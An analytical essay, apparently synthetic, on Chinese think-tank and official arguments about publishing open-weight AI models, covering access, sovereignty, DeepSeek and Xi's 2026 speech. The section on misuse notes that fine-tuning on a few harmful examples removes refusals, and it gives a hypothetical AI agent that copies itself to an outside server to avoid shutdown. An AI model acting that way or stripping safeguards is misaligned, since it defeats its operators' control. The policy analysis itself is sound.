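# Chinese think-tank arguments on open-source AI: safety, sovereignty and access

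## Open-weight models and the Chinese institutions that write about them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, have published many of the strongest open-weight models. Chinese universities, state research institutes, company institutes and independent groups have debated whether developers should keep publishing them as they grow more capable. Supporters point to cheaper innovation, less dependence on foreign suppliers and access for developing countries. Critics worry that people will use published models to do harm, that AI systems may one day escape their operators' control, and that nobody can recall a model once it is published.

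The argument matters outside China because the models are used abroad. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for US developers. Downloads are a rough measure of the models' spread, since users run them on their own machines and no central source records where they end up.

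### What a downloader gets

A language model consists of an architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations, and a very large set of numbers used in those calculations, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer runs text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. The weights then contain what the model has learned, and they are stored as ordinary computer files. Alibaba's Qwen3 family runs from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion. A model of around one billion parameters can run on a phone, but the largest need powerful servers.

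Users of a hosted service never handle these files. They send text to the provider's computers through an app or an application programming interface (API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another) and get an answer. The provider can log the request, refuse it, close the account, or suddenly change the model.

Someone who downloads the model needs no such permission. A hospital can run it on its own premises and keep patient data there. A university can examine the model's internal workings, which an API does not expose. A developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and then publish the altered version. Fine-tuning can, for instance, improve the model's command of a language that commercial companies neglect.

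Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that users often access DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models through those companies' own apps and APIs, in which case the company holds their data, as it would with any closed service.

### Two meanings of "open source"

Chinese authors mostly call these models open source (开源). The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold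 data it cannot legally share, such as medical records, but must describe that data.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. According to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the initiative's FAQ page, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Neither list includes a Chinese model, and the initiative does not certify individual systems.

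Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Source AI*, a report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, use a much looser definition. They define open-source AI as a way of producing and applying AI in which developers publish elements such as software, tools, frameworks, models and datasets for others to use or rework. They contrast this with closed models, where users receive only a finished product or service. The list is illustrative and sets no minimum, so a developer who publishes weights but discloses nothing about the data still qualifies. The looseness seems deliberate, since Jia and colleagues argue that the four freedoms suit AI poorly because few people have the means to exercise them alone, and they put cooperation at the centre instead.

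Meinhardt and colleagues compared four leading Chinese models, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, as they stood in December 2025. The developers of all four had released weights, architecture, code and a technical report. Qwen3 used the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 used the MIT licence. Both licences allow almost any use. Kimi K2 used a modified MIT licence that required attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. All four models comfortably meet the Shanghai definition, but none appears to meet the Open Source Initiative's, because Meinhardt and colleagues recorded no release of training data and no equivalent account of it.

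Some Chinese authors apply the strict definition of open source unevenly. Wang, Huang and Zhong (2025) wrote *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* ("The open-source large model DeepSeek achieves three firsts") for CCID, a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They restate the requirements for code, parameters and training data, and dismiss most self-described open-source models as half-open "black boxes". They then present DeepSeek as an example of good practice, citing its downloadable code and weights, five code libraries released within a week in February 2025, its published methods and its MIT licence. They offer nothing on its training data, so DeepSeek also looks half-open by their own test.

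Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish open-weight from open-source models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote with Z.AI staff for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. They say that most of the frontier models people call open source are only open-weight. Weights are enough to use and adapt a model, but not to find out what the developer trained it on or to rebuild it from scratch.

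### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot withdraw weights that other people have already downloaded. Deleting the original file leaves those copies in place, and changing the licence does not stop people who ignore licences. Tse and colleagues therefore call release "one-directional". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Irreversibility also appeals to users who fear losing access, because a company or government that changes its mind cannot take back a copy already on their disks.

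A hosted service normally has several safeguards. The developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, separate filters screen inputs and outputs, and staff can watch for patterns of abuse, suspend accounts, or fix a newly found weakness for every user at once. Only the trained refusals are in the weights that users download. A developer may publish a filter alongside the model, but whoever runs the model can leave it switched off. Fixes reach downloaded copies only if their holders install them.

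Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can also remove a model's refusals. In experiments that Tse and colleagues review, the model itself would produce these examples, so an attacker did not have to collect them. Companies that fine-tune a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals without noticing.

Fine-tuning can also override the safeguards on hosted models, since some providers let customers do it through an API. The largest models require hardware and expertise that most wrongdoers lack. Tse and colleagues accept that this concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors, but add that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.

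### Misuse, loss of control and marginal risk

Misuse is deliberate harm that a person does with a model, as when a criminal fine-tunes a downloaded coding model to write ransomware. Publishing a model's weights affects this risk because people can then run the model without a provider who might notice the misuse.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop. For example, an AI agent that manages a firm's servers might copy itself to an outside machine to avoid being shut down, even though nobody intended harm. It is less clear for loss of control than for misuse that open release raises the risk. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks that open release aggravates because they found no substantial evidence that it is worse with open weights than with proprietary models. They say they will add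 it if such evidence appears, and they still include it among the dangers for which they set limits.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from an expert group under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. A new model that writes convincing phishing emails adds almost no marginal risk if free tools already write them, but the first downloadable model that could find unknown flaws in banking software would add a lot.

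The measure depends heavily on the baseline. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps can add up to a large increase even though each step looked acceptable. Tse and colleagues accept this and recommend that developers review the cumulative trend as well as the individual model.

### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection against accidents, and security, meaning protection against enemies, so English translators have to pick one. It appears as "security" in the English name of the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, which drafts many of China's AI standards, and as "safety" in the title of the committee's best-known AI document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*.

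The choice between "safety" and "security" can change what a reader thinks a text is about. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, often uses "safety/security" to keep both meanings. It uses the term for the assessments that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require of providers. These assessments focus mainly on politically sensitive content, but an English reader who sees "safety assessment" may well imagine tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

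The developer survey in the Shanghai Jiao Tong report has the same difficulty. One question is whether open source helps raise the level of AI *anquan*, but the survey does not define the word, so respondents could have had software flaws, data leaks or harmful answers in mind. The harms that an author lists next to the word are usually a better guide to its meaning than the English term.

China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes calls itself the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but its Chinese name puts development first and describes a research network.

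### Who writes, and what they stand to gain

University centres produce much of the policy writing. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels for policy ideas in China, often as advisers to senior leaders. They also note that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. A well-received report gains a centre the attention of ministries and a place in international meetings. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University has several overlapping roles. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, has signed international statements on extreme AI risks, and was a guiding adviser to the Shanghai Jiao Tong report in favour of open-source AI.

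Law scholars have a more specific stake. It is still unsettled who is liable for the harm when someone modifies a published model and misuses it, and legal experts take part in the debate over how to regulate the most advanced systems. A scholar whose proposed liability rule or exemption is adopted in a statute has had more influence than most think-tank authors, which gives law scholars a reason to write their proposals as workable clauses.

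State-affiliated institutes answer to a ministry or depend on public money. CCID does research for the government and, by its own description, coordinates more than twenty bodies, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. The brief by Wang, Huang and Zhong closely fits CCID's interest in industrial growth. They advise the government to speed up work built on open models, spread them through industry, teach the public to use them and encourage firms to expand abroad together. They make no safety recommendations. Other institutes have mixed roles. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tests models for risks, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence both tests models and publishes its own.

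Standards experts work through bodies such as Technical Committee 260, which has called in its frameworks for clearer rules on disclosing risks and on prohibited uses. These experts write precise requirements, and their work has more influence when more companies adopt them. Companies also have reason to take part, because a firm that helps draft a standard can steer it towards its existing practices.

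The commercial interest is easiest to see in company institutes. AliResearch belongs to Alibaba, which gives away its Qwen models and sells the cloud computing that customers run them on. Meinhardt and colleagues find that Chinese developers in general hope free models will build a large user base for paid products. Alibaba also runs ModelScope, China's main platform for sharing models. Jia and colleagues counted more than 16 million developers there in July 2025. According to an April 2026 report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, the platform had over 25 million users and had given them more than 100 million hours of free computing time. Two of the eight drafters of the Shanghai Jiao Tong report came from AliResearch, and ModelScope advertised the report's survey. These ties don't make the findings false, but the respondents were already using an open-model platform.

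There are fewer independent groups. Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and its standing depends on being useful to both Chinese developers and foreign safety researchers. It wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models, and Tse and colleagues cite the staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. The partnership makes the framework more likely to be used inside a company, but it also means that Z.AI helped write rules by which others might judge it.

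### Official, guided and personal texts

Only a small part of this writing states government policy. Official texts include the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, and speeches by the leadership. The German broadcaster DW reported that Xi Jinping criticised the "overextension of the concept of national security" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, while Beijing promoted open source and inclusive AI. Readers can infer from such texts what China wants other governments to hear, but the texts do not oblige any company to publish a model. Meinhardt and colleagues write that the state has supported open models mostly by creating favourable conditions rather than by direct subsidy, and that a serious AI incident could quickly end that support. The frameworks of Technical Committee 260 are also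 official, but as guidance rather than law.

Texts written for officials or under their guidance rank below these. The Shanghai Jiao Tong report lists two city agencies as guiding bodies, one for the economy and information technology and one for internet regulation. The CCID brief makes its recommendations directly to government and appears on a Commerce Ministry website, but three named authors signed it. Neither text names a paying client, so "commissioned" may be too strong for either. It is reasonable to infer that officials found the contents acceptable or useful, but it would be a mistake to quote them as decisions of the Chinese state.

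Speeches, opinion articles and reports by independent groups express only the views of the people who wrote them. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated" by AI. Xi had praised his scientific work in a public letter shortly before. Such a well-regarded scientist could say this at a major public event in China, so the subject is open for discussion there, but his speech does not show that the leadership agrees with him.

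## How Chinese writing on open models changed after DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Within weeks Chinese newspapers and policy institutes were presenting open source as China's contribution to the world. R1 probably prompted this change, although Chinese officials had backed open source for years and many of the arguments of 2025 had appeared in print in the summer of 2024. By July 2026, with Chinese models nearing the capabilities of the best American models, Xi Jinping was praising openness and warning of loss of control in the same speech.

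### Open source and access before 2025

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces Xi's phrase in that speech, "open source and openness" (开源开放), to the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan. There it meant open software development and the sharing of technical advances between sectors. It could not have referred to large language models, because Google researchers had published the paper that led to them only weeks earlier. State media later used the phrase for cloud computing and datasets, according to *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a July 2026 article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist.

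The Chinese government made open source a national priority in its 14th Five-Year Plan, published in 2021. According to The Strategist, the government reasoned that institutions speed up scientific and technological development when they publish their code. This argument is about China's own industry and doesn't depend on foreigners using the code.

In October 2023, Xi added an international programme, the Global AI Governance Initiative. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University summarises it in *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* as a call to balance development with security and to build an "open, fair, and effective governance framework". The word "open" here describes the rules, so the phrase does not settle whether companies should publish their models.

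In July 2024, six months before R1, Chinese officials and newspapers were already using the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai to make most of the case for helping poorer countries get access to AI. A commentary in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2024) warned that an "AI divide" was squeezing developing countries, and blamed technological dependence, blockades and data leaks. Premier Li Qiang told the conference that countries should close the "intelligence divide" and help developing countries build their capacity, according to *推动人工智能共治共享,世界需要“中国方案”* (2024) on Huanqiu, the website of the Party newspaper *Global Times*. Three days before the conference opened, the UN General Assembly had adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on the same subject.

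Officials proposed different means in 2024 than in the following year. Li asked for joint research, cross-border data flows, free trade in equipment and connected infrastructure. The conference also issued a Shanghai Declaration calling for technology transfer and a fair distribution of AI infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *共同走向更加美好的智能未来* (2024). A Chinese company can publish model weights online without anyone's consent, but most of the 2024 proposals depended on the consent of other governments, and Washington was already refusing to let China buy advanced chips.

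Wenhui Daily reported that scholars at a forum during the same conference discussed how countries could cooperate to prevent "extreme risks" from the rapid development of frontier AI.

### One research team before and after

The group that wrote the Shanghai Jiao Tong report on open-source AI had released an earlier report, on AI and global public goods, at that 2024 conference. A global public good is something all countries can use without using it up. Two members of the group, Jia Kai and Zhao Jing, later applied the idea to safety in an English paper with fourteen co-authors, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025). The paper starts from how powerful AI may become, including through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. It calls safe development and deployment one of the most pressing problems of governance.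 A reliable test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would be an example of such a public good. It would protect every country, and one country's use of it would not make it less useful to the others. Since countries benefit whether or not they pay, each has a reason to leave the work to someone else.

By July 2025 the group had made openness central to its argument. In the Shanghai Jiao Tong report, Jia and colleagues argued that governments and companies were wrong to treat AI as a race for resources. Strong models had begun to appear despite tight limits on resources, so spending the most no longer guaranteed a lead. Progress also depended on mathematics, model architecture and whole computing systems at once, so there was no single target to race towards. And AI benefits society only when people use it widely, outside the laboratories competing to build it.

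They proposed cooperation through open source instead of the race, and described the change as a move from a Nash equilibrium to a Kantian one. In a Nash equilibrium, each party makes the choice that serves it best given what the others are doing, while in a Kantian equilibrium, each makes the choice it would want everyone to make. A company that follows Nash reasoning keeps its weights private if its rivals do, but one that follows Kantian reasoning publishes them because it would like its rivals to publish theirs.

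Safety is less central in the 2025 report than in the 2024 framework. The 2024 framework treated safety as the shared good, which countries had to work together to produce. The 2025 report instead treats open-source AI as the shared good and safety as one of its possible benefits, for instance in the survey question on *anquan*. A note refers readers to the 2024 report for the discussion of public goods.

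The group's change in emphasis could owe much to a change of co-authors, rather than to DeepSeek alone. Jia and Zhao's English paper on safety came out in March 2025, two months after R1. Blomquist and colleagues' list of affiliations shows that Jia and Zhao wrote it with researchers from Oxford and Concordia AI. For the open-source report, the group worked with staff from Alibaba's research institute. In the month that report appeared, Xue Lan, who had advised on it, signed a statement warning that advanced AI might deceive people and escape their control.

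### The commentaries of February 2025

Newspapers responded to DeepSeek sooner than universities did. On 24 February 2025 the *Global Times* published *DeepSeek助力“全球南方”强化“数智主权”* ("DeepSeek helps the Global South strengthen digital-intelligence sovereignty") by Shi Anbin and Zheng En, who study international communication at Tsinghua University. Shi is also Party secretary of its journalism school. Shi and Zheng argue that the United States and other Western countries subject the Global South to a form of "data colonialism" through their control of advanced chips and cloud platforms. As evidence they cite a Stanford study which found that mainstream language models make far more errors of meaning in Global South languages than in English.

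Shi and Zheng call their remedy digital-intelligence sovereignty (数智主权). It has a technical side, control over the technologies a country relies on, and a cultural one. They expect models that handle many languages well to help China and developing countries express themselves and be heard. This emphasis is natural for communication scholars, and it makes their idea of sovereignty broader than the freedom to run a model on one's own server. They also link China's interests to those of the Global South without asking whether a country that replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one has become more sovereign.

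Part of Shi and Zheng's technical case is doubtful. They write that DeepSeek links the data centres of universities and companies in several countries through "federated learning", in which separate organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own data. They offer no evidence that DeepSeek trained its models this way, and publishing a finished model's weights is not federated learning. They are more careful about China's position, conceding that DeepSeek is still short of computing power and supporting industry and is some way from leading the field. They do not discuss how open models could be misused.

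Four days later, Yu (2025) took up access in *以开源破局,中国开启AI合作新纪元* ("Breaking through with open source, China opens a new era of AI cooperation"), published in *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry. Yu Haoyuan's term for it is 技术平权, literally "equal rights in technology". He bases this on DeepSeek's licence, which lets anyone use, copy, alter, redistribute or sell its models, and run them on their own servers to keep data private. He names companies that had already adapted DeepSeek's work or built on it, including the education firm Ruangguru in Indonesia, Yandex in Russia and Yotta in India. He writes that AI is moving from "unipolar hegemony" to "multipolar coexistence", and that China is accepting its responsibility to supply an international public good.

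Yu's chronology undercuts the idea of a sudden change. He calls DeepSeek one stage in the maturing of a Chinese open-source system, citing the 2017 plan, the 14th Five-Year Plan and another Chinese open model, MiniMax-01, released four days before R1. Yu writes for a ministry newspaper and so has a motive to credit state planning, but these dates are correct. However, he wrongly places China's UN resolution on capacity building at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The General Assembly had adopted it in July 2024.

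### The "three firsts" memo

The commentaries were written for newspaper readers, while CCID, the institute under the industry ministry, wrote its memo of 1 April 2025 for government. In the memo, Wang, Huang and Zhong claim three firsts for DeepSeek, in technology, use and industry.

The technological first is a "second path" for developing large models. The first path relies on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Wang, Huang and Zhong believe this finding had led people to assume that resources decide everything. They cite the $500 billion American Stargate project, a French plan worth €109 billion and Meta's intended spending of $60–65 billion in 2025. They argue that DeepSeek showed a developer could improve a model's reasoning using only reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded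 for successful answers. They expect this to make "small and beautiful" models possible where computing power is limited.

The memo conflates savings in training models with savings in running them. A better training method helps organisations that build models, mainly Chinese companies facing American chip controls. Wang, Huang and Zhong's argument about poorer countries relies instead on DeepSeek's low running costs and prices. A ministry in Africa that downloads R1 gets a model that is cheaper to run, but it comes no closer to training its own. The strongest models that followed were also large, and Webster noted in August 2026 that the most capable open models could need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

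The second of these firsts was mass adoption. The DeepSeek app reached 16 million downloads in 18 days, about twice as many as ChatGPT over the same period, and had passed 30 million daily users by 1 February. Yu reports that it topped app-store rankings in 140 countries and regions. These figures are weak evidence for open source itself, because people were using a free app that runs on DeepSeek's servers, and a free closed model might have done as well.

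The memo has better evidence for the third of its firsts, an "Android moment", named after the free operating system on which phone makers around the world built their products. More than ten Chinese chip companies had adapted their hardware to DeepSeek's models, as had AMD in the United States, and Amazon and the main Chinese cloud companies were offering R1. They could do this quickly because the weights were public. This is the same benefit to industry that the government had wanted from open source in 2021, and DeepSeek was now a successful example of it.

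### The state plans of July and August 2025

Official documents took up the theme in more guarded language. In July 2025, the World AI Conference issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which contained thirteen proposals. The following month, China Daily presented the plan as a commitment to open-source cooperation and inclusive access for the Global South, and cited DeepSeek as proof of China's progress. *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025), an editorial the newspaper published during the conference, had presented China's proposals that summer as a continuation of the 2023 initiative and a 2024 capacity-building plan.

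Other parts of the plan were less publicized. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on the conference, the drafters also proposed a compliance system for open source, technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, shared testing and ways to trace misuse. Concordia AI adds that the plan came out under the conference's name rather than directly from the central government, and that nobody had been publicly assigned to carry it out.

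Speakers at the conference went further than the plan. Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, said that AI in charge of its own training could become impossible for humans to predict or control. They spoke while enthusiasm for DeepSeek was still high, which suggests that Chinese caution began before 2026.

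In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" opinions, a programme for spreading AI through the economy and society. In a commentary on Huanqiu the following spring, Wang Yuanfeng cites a State Council document from that August to support his view that a stronger open-source ecosystem had become an important direction for Chinese AI. He contrasts Chinese sharing with an American wish to "win alone", and says the American industry treats data as the new oil while China treats it as water.

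### Caution reaches Xi's speeches

The case for access stayed prominent in 2026. In June, an opinion article from the state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), contrasted "open-source commons" with "closed-source capitalism", but also argued that human values should set the limits on how AI operates. On 17 July, Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference and offered "four views" on international AI development.

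The first view was about openness and shared benefit, and included the line that made headlines, "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the second, he asked countries to be more aware of risk and to "ensure security and controllability". Near the end, he called for better measures to guard against loss of control. Many commentators took the first view as a decision to keep publishing frontier models. Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks they overlooked what came after it. He believes the leadership is embracing open models and security equally, and has not yet decided how to balance them.

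Webster supports this reading of the speech with the history of the formula. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security the precondition of development, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to giving both equal weight. The history makes Webster's reading convincing, but Xi would probably have balanced the two in any year, so the pairing alone cannot show that anything changed in 2026.

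The explicit reference to loss of control was new. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University project's collection of specialists' responses, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Xi had used the term in January, but at a closed Politburo session on future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group finds it notable that Xi gave prominence to "inherent and secondary" risks, since Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. In her view, officials saw the dangers of frontier models as remote while Chinese models lagged, but can no longer do so now that the gap has narrowed.

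Arcesati is less sure what Xi meant. "Control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had stressed preserving human judgement. Webster accepts that the word is broad, but thinks it would cover the disasters that safety researchers fear.

Commentators also disagree about how much Xi promised on openness. Webster thinks the old slogan now refers to open weights, among other things. The Strategist argues that it is vague enough to let Beijing drop open models altogether if it had to. It cites the conference chair's statement, which calls an open-source ecosystem an important path to inclusive AI but asks governments to respect companies' own choices. Alibaba, which had kept the weights of Qwen-3.7 private, seems to have taken the speech as encouragement. Two days later, it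 said that Qwen-3.8 would be open.

### What DeepSeek began and what it amplified

DeepSeek amplified arguments that were already present in Chinese writing. By July 2024, officials or academics were already calling for equal access for developing countries, closing the AI divide and treating AI as a public good. Support for open source was older still, and the law scholar Zhou Hui was writing about graded rules in 2024, also before DeepSeek became famous. DeepSeek gave Chinese authors a well-known example and brought these arguments from specialist and diplomatic texts into newspapers and policy memos.

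Two parts of the argument do look new. The first is the "second path", which depended on a model like R1. Before January 2025, no Chinese developer had shown the world so strikingly that a leading model could be built with limited computing power. The second is China's role. In 2024 Li asked other countries to lower their barriers, while in 2025 Yu could describe China as the supplier of something the world was already using. Shi and Zheng's sovereignty argument depends on that change, since it requires a strong alternative to American models that a developing country can obtain.

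Even these claims rest on a few prominent texts of different kinds, and a newspaper column will always sound bolder than a diplomatic declaration. Comparing the same journals and newspapers over several years would be a better test. American chip controls and China's diplomacy at the UN were also pushing authors towards the same themes, so some of the 2025 writing would probably have appeared without R1.

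The turn to caution has at least three possible causes. The first, suggested by Lu, is that Chinese models have become strong enough to be dangerous. The second is financial. An article in The Strategist cites an April 2026 analysis that concluded Chinese companies could not afford to keep training expensive models and giving them away. It also reports that, according to staff at Moonshot AI, the company's researchers favoured open release while its marketing team wanted the revenue of a closed product. The third is the wish to keep valuable technology in China. Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had met AI companies in private to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models, and draft export rules followed in October. A government worried mainly about losing technology could let Chinese companies keep sharing weights with each other, but one that feared misuse or loss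 of control would want tests and limits at home too. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina collection, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish.

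## The case for open models from access, sovereignty and innovation

Chinese supporters of open models argue from access, sovereignty and innovation, and a reader can accept one of these arguments while rejecting the others. The access argument depends on weights that anyone can download, but a private copy from the developer might work just as well for a ministry worried about sovereignty or a chipmaker that wants a model to test.

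### Cooperation instead of a race

Jia and colleagues give the fullest version of the access argument in *Open-Source AI*, the Shanghai Jiao Tong report of July 2025. They reject the view that AI is a race for resources, so they have to explain why rival developers would share their work. Their explanation is a theory of cooperation with three parts, which they call relationality (关联性), consensus (共识性) and recursion (递归性).

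Relationality means that developers depend on one another and should take this into account when making decisions. For instance, progress in mathematical reasoning may have to wait for better libraries of formal mathematical rules, which a model company may not have. Consensus means that the parties share some beliefs or interests, and that cooperation is valuable because it brings these out. Recursion is the step from those beliefs to a decision. A developer that recognises its dependence on others and sees a common interest moves from Nash to Kantian reasoning and makes the choice it would want everyone to make. Jia and colleagues explain this attitude with Confucius's rule not to do to others what one would not want done to oneself.

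The difference is clear in an example where two companies, A and B, each decide whether to publish a model. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are only illustrative, because Jia and colleagues give none.

| | B publishes | B stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A stays closed** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both companies publish their models, each can build on the other's work. If only A publishes, B learns from A's model and keeps its own to sell. Each company does better by staying closed whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other publishes and 2 instead of 1 if the other does not. Both therefore stay closed and get 2 each, which is the Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer the outcome in which both publish and get 3 each. A Kantian company considers only the outcomes in which both companies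 act the same way. It publishes because everyone gets 3 if everyone publishes and 2 if everyone stays closed.

This works only if both companies reason in the same way. If A uses Kantian reasoning and B uses Nash reasoning, A publishes and gets 1, while B gets 4. Jia and colleagues call on everyone involved to build institutions and a morality that favour cooperation, but they don't say what would keep a company cooperating once closing its models became profitable.

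The Kantian test does not always favour publication either. The payoffs in the table are those of two companies and leave out everyone a published model might harm. A developer whose model could help someone design a pathogen may well not want every developer to publish such a model, and by the same reasoning it should then keep the weights private. Jia and colleagues partly accept this. They write that recognising the importance of open source does not mean letting it develop without order, and they single out the release of frontier models as a challenge for safety governance.

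In open-source software, cooperation was a by-product of the freedom to use and change code. Jia and colleagues make cooperation the aim, but they admit that models are too complex and opaque for volunteers to write together as they write software. Cooperation in China has mostly consisted of platforms providing tools and computing power and users adapting finished models. The best evidence Jia and colleagues offer is the record of Alibaba's Qwen, which has been the world's leading base for derivative models since October 2024. This is real sharing on a large scale, but it is mainly many people building on one company's releases, so it is weak evidence about whether rival laboratories will give up an advantage for each other's sake.

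### The survey of ModelScope users

From 14 to 19 July 2025, Jia and colleagues ran what they believe was the first survey of participants in Chinese open-source AI. They recruited through ModelScope's home page and developer groups, and received 1,136 valid responses.

The respondents were enthusiastic about openness in general. Seventy per cent said they had joined the community because they agreed that AI should be open, and 43% because the community's computing power and tools made models easier to use. They were more divided on why someone would choose an open or a closed model.

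| Reason for choosing a model | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | 56% | 29% |
| Easier to deploy | 48% | 27% |
| Better control of security risks | 32% | 43% |
| Higher performance or quality | 12% | 27% |

Jia and colleagues report that control of security risks was the most common reason for choosing a closed model. They conclude that open models attract users by being cheap and practical, while closed ones compete on risk control. The question referred to the security of "systems", so many respondents were probably thinking of leaks and intrusions at their own companies. The 43% is therefore weak evidence about their views on biological weapons or loss of control.

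The survey also asked what most hindered companies from adopting open-source AI. The text begins with insufficient openness, which 36% chose. It calls this share fairly high and takes it as a sign that developers should open up further. In the accompanying chart, however, the most common answer is unknown security risks, at 37%. The text mentions that figure only to compare it with the 23% who chose compliance problems, and infers that the community fears uncertainty more than breaking known rules. The one-point gap between security risks and insufficient openness is too small to rank them, since even a perfectly random sample of 1,136 people would have a margin of error of about three points. The two answers are best treated as tied, although they point towards opposite policies.

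The sample was far from random, since users of a platform for open models are likely to favour openness already. The 70% support for the open-source idea is therefore not a reliable estimate of support among Chinese developers in general, let alone the public. The same bias makes the eleven-point lead for closed models on security more credible, because one would expect these respondents to understate the advantages of closed models.

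Alibaba's involvement calls for similar care. One of the two drafters from its research institute, Peng Jingzhi, also helped write ModelScope's report nine months later. To their credit, the drafters published figures that were awkward for their argument. Alibaba's commercial interest is more likely to have affected which questions they asked and which results they put first.

### From open source to open resources

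Two reports from a think-tank programme run by the World Internet Conference extended the access argument in April 2026. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote one of them, *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem*, for ModelScope. Their central idea is a move from "open source" to "open resource", which they credit to Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. They argue that publishing code alone does little for students and small companies, who cannot afford to train a large model. These users also need the weights, the training methods and data, tools for adapting the model and some computing power. The point about access is sensible, though ModelScope supplies most of these resources.

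The report's strongest material concerns people whose needs are too unusual to interest a large company. A visually impaired developer, whom Dai and colleagues call Teacher Wu, wanted a system to recognise traffic lights at pedestrian crossings. He started from YOLO, a family of small image-recognition models. His team filmed nearly 100 videos of city streets, extracted 3,390 usable images and paid freelancers 200 yuan (about $28) to label them. Another developer, Xu Fan, built guidance glasses for blind people from parts costing about 100 yuan. Neither developer could have paid to train a model from scratch.

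These cases support publishing small models, which run on cheap devices and add little to anyone's ability to do harm. But the dispute over open weights is mostly about the very largest models, and the cases do not show that these users would lose much if developers withheld only those. The report does not distinguish between small models and the very largest ones.

Dai and colleagues also claim that openness is the best route to safety, writing that "stagnation is the greatest insecurity". They argue that more people test open models in more situations, that communities share filters and testing tools, and that people trust a technology they can examine. Their main example is the scrutiny of DeepSeek-R1. The security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database exposed to the internet, and HiddenLayer found ways to make the model leak information through its reasoning. HiddenLayer's tests are relevant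 because they concerned the model, but the exposed database was a fault in DeepSeek's servers, which outsiders could have found just as easily if the company had never released the model's weights. The report's footnote for the Wiz finding leads to a news story about the number of disabled people in China, and several other footnotes are just as misplaced.

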